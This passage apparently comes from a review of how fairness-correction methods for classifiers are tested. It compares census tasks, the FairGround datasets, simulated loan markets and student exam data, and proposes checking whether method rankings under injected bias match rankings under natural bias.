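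They tested the result on 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, made by combining five questions, three group attributes and eight states, and on 12 tasks from other sources. On the census tasks, fairness gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of the strongest comparable model, but accuracy was 2% to 11% lower.

This is good evidence that a model that learns to narrow gaps on artificial data can also narrow them on real data. But the researchers scored accuracy against the recorded outcomes, so, as usual with ordinary data, the experiment can't show whether the model's decisions became more correct. The 120 tasks are also less varied than they might seem, because they all come from a single survey. Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tables may not reflect the social structure behind real group attributes.

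*ABCFair* also compares methods on census data, where their ranking depended on the form of the output. On one task, a method that sets separate cut-offs for each group matched the uncorrected model's accuracy of about 79% on yes-or-no decisions. When ranking people, however, it put a positive case above a negative one only about 70% of the time, compared with 81% for the uncorrected model.

#### A broad collection of real datasets

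The comparison by Simson and colleagues, described earlier, used the FairGround collection. Its datasets range from 118 records to more than 3.2 million, but nearly 60% of them come from the United States. The researchers trained 5,440 models and found that many of the corrections changed a score by no more than 0.01.

They also tried to predict how well each method would do from the characteristics of the dataset. How easily a model could identify a person's group from the other features mattered for all the methods. Ceccon and colleagues had found that the same characteristic determined how much harm wrong labels did in their experiments with injected bias. This agreement is some reason to think that experiments with injected bias can be used to identify which characteristics of a dataset matter, even if they can't be used to predict how well a method will do on a particular dataset.

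#### Simulated loan markets

A simulation can show how disadvantage builds up over time. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which people in group A start with more wealth and are more likely to have a job, a car and a house. Wealth and education increase a person's trust, and people with enough trust can join a network whose members exchange money. Group B therefore benefits less from the network. In some scenarios, the lender also raises the scores of applicants in A and lowers those in B by up to 60%.

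Inácio and colleagues compared four corrections with an uncorrected model in 16 scenarios. When the models learned from all the data at once, a demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in every scenario. The fairness score combined the demographic parity gap with the equal opportunity gap, so it directly measured what the constraint is designed to reduce. The constraint never ranked first for predictive performance.

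A simulation like this could provide an answer key if researchers ran the same applicants through a market without the lender's penalty. They would still have to decide whether the fair version should include the unequal starting wealth.

The table compares these options with the deletion test.

| Test data | Source of the disparity | Answer key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair dataset with deleted positives | Researcher | Original labels | The bias may not resemble any real one |
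| Student data with two labels | Prejudice of participants | Exam results | One small dataset with no missing people |
| Census tasks | Society and the survey | None | Can show narrower gaps but not repair |
| FairGround | Many sources, mostly unknown | None | Different causes are mixed together |
| Simulated loan market | Rules chosen by the researcher | Possible, but not used in the ranking | Results depend on the rules |

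### Do methods rank the same on both kinds of bias?

A deletion test would be much more useful if the methods that did best on it also did best on natural bias. None of the studies above checks this by ranking the same methods on both kinds of bias in the same dataset, but two come close.

Adriaensen and colleagues tested a method they had designed themselves, along with several standard corrections, on simulated label bias and on the participants' guesses about students. Their method did best on both. On the simulated data, it performed about as well as a model trained on unbiased labels. On the student data, it fell further short of that standard, even though they again assumed that the amount of bias was known. They suggest that the guesses contained other biases that their model did not include. The simulated results therefore overstated how well the method worked on the student data.

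The other comparison is *Where to Intervene?*, which uses privacy-protected copies of one simulated and three real datasets. Two methods that correct predictions after training worked well on all four. Grid search, which trains many models under different fairness penalties and picks the best, helped on the simulated dataset but did not reliably help on the other three. The simulated results therefore matched the real ones for the first two methods but not for grid search. The researchers scored the models on data with the same biases as the training data, so the comparison measures the size of the gaps, not whether the methods repaired the bias.

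The student data would allow a direct test. Researchers could measure the gap in the participants' guesses, then create the same gap in the exam results, once by deletion and once by random relabelling. They could train the ten methods from *ABCFair* on all three versions and score every model against the original exam results. With ten methods, the correlation between two rankings would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers should also rank the methods twice on the guesses, with different seeds. If those two rankings disagree, the dataset is too small to show whether rankings under injected bias predict rankings on the guesses.
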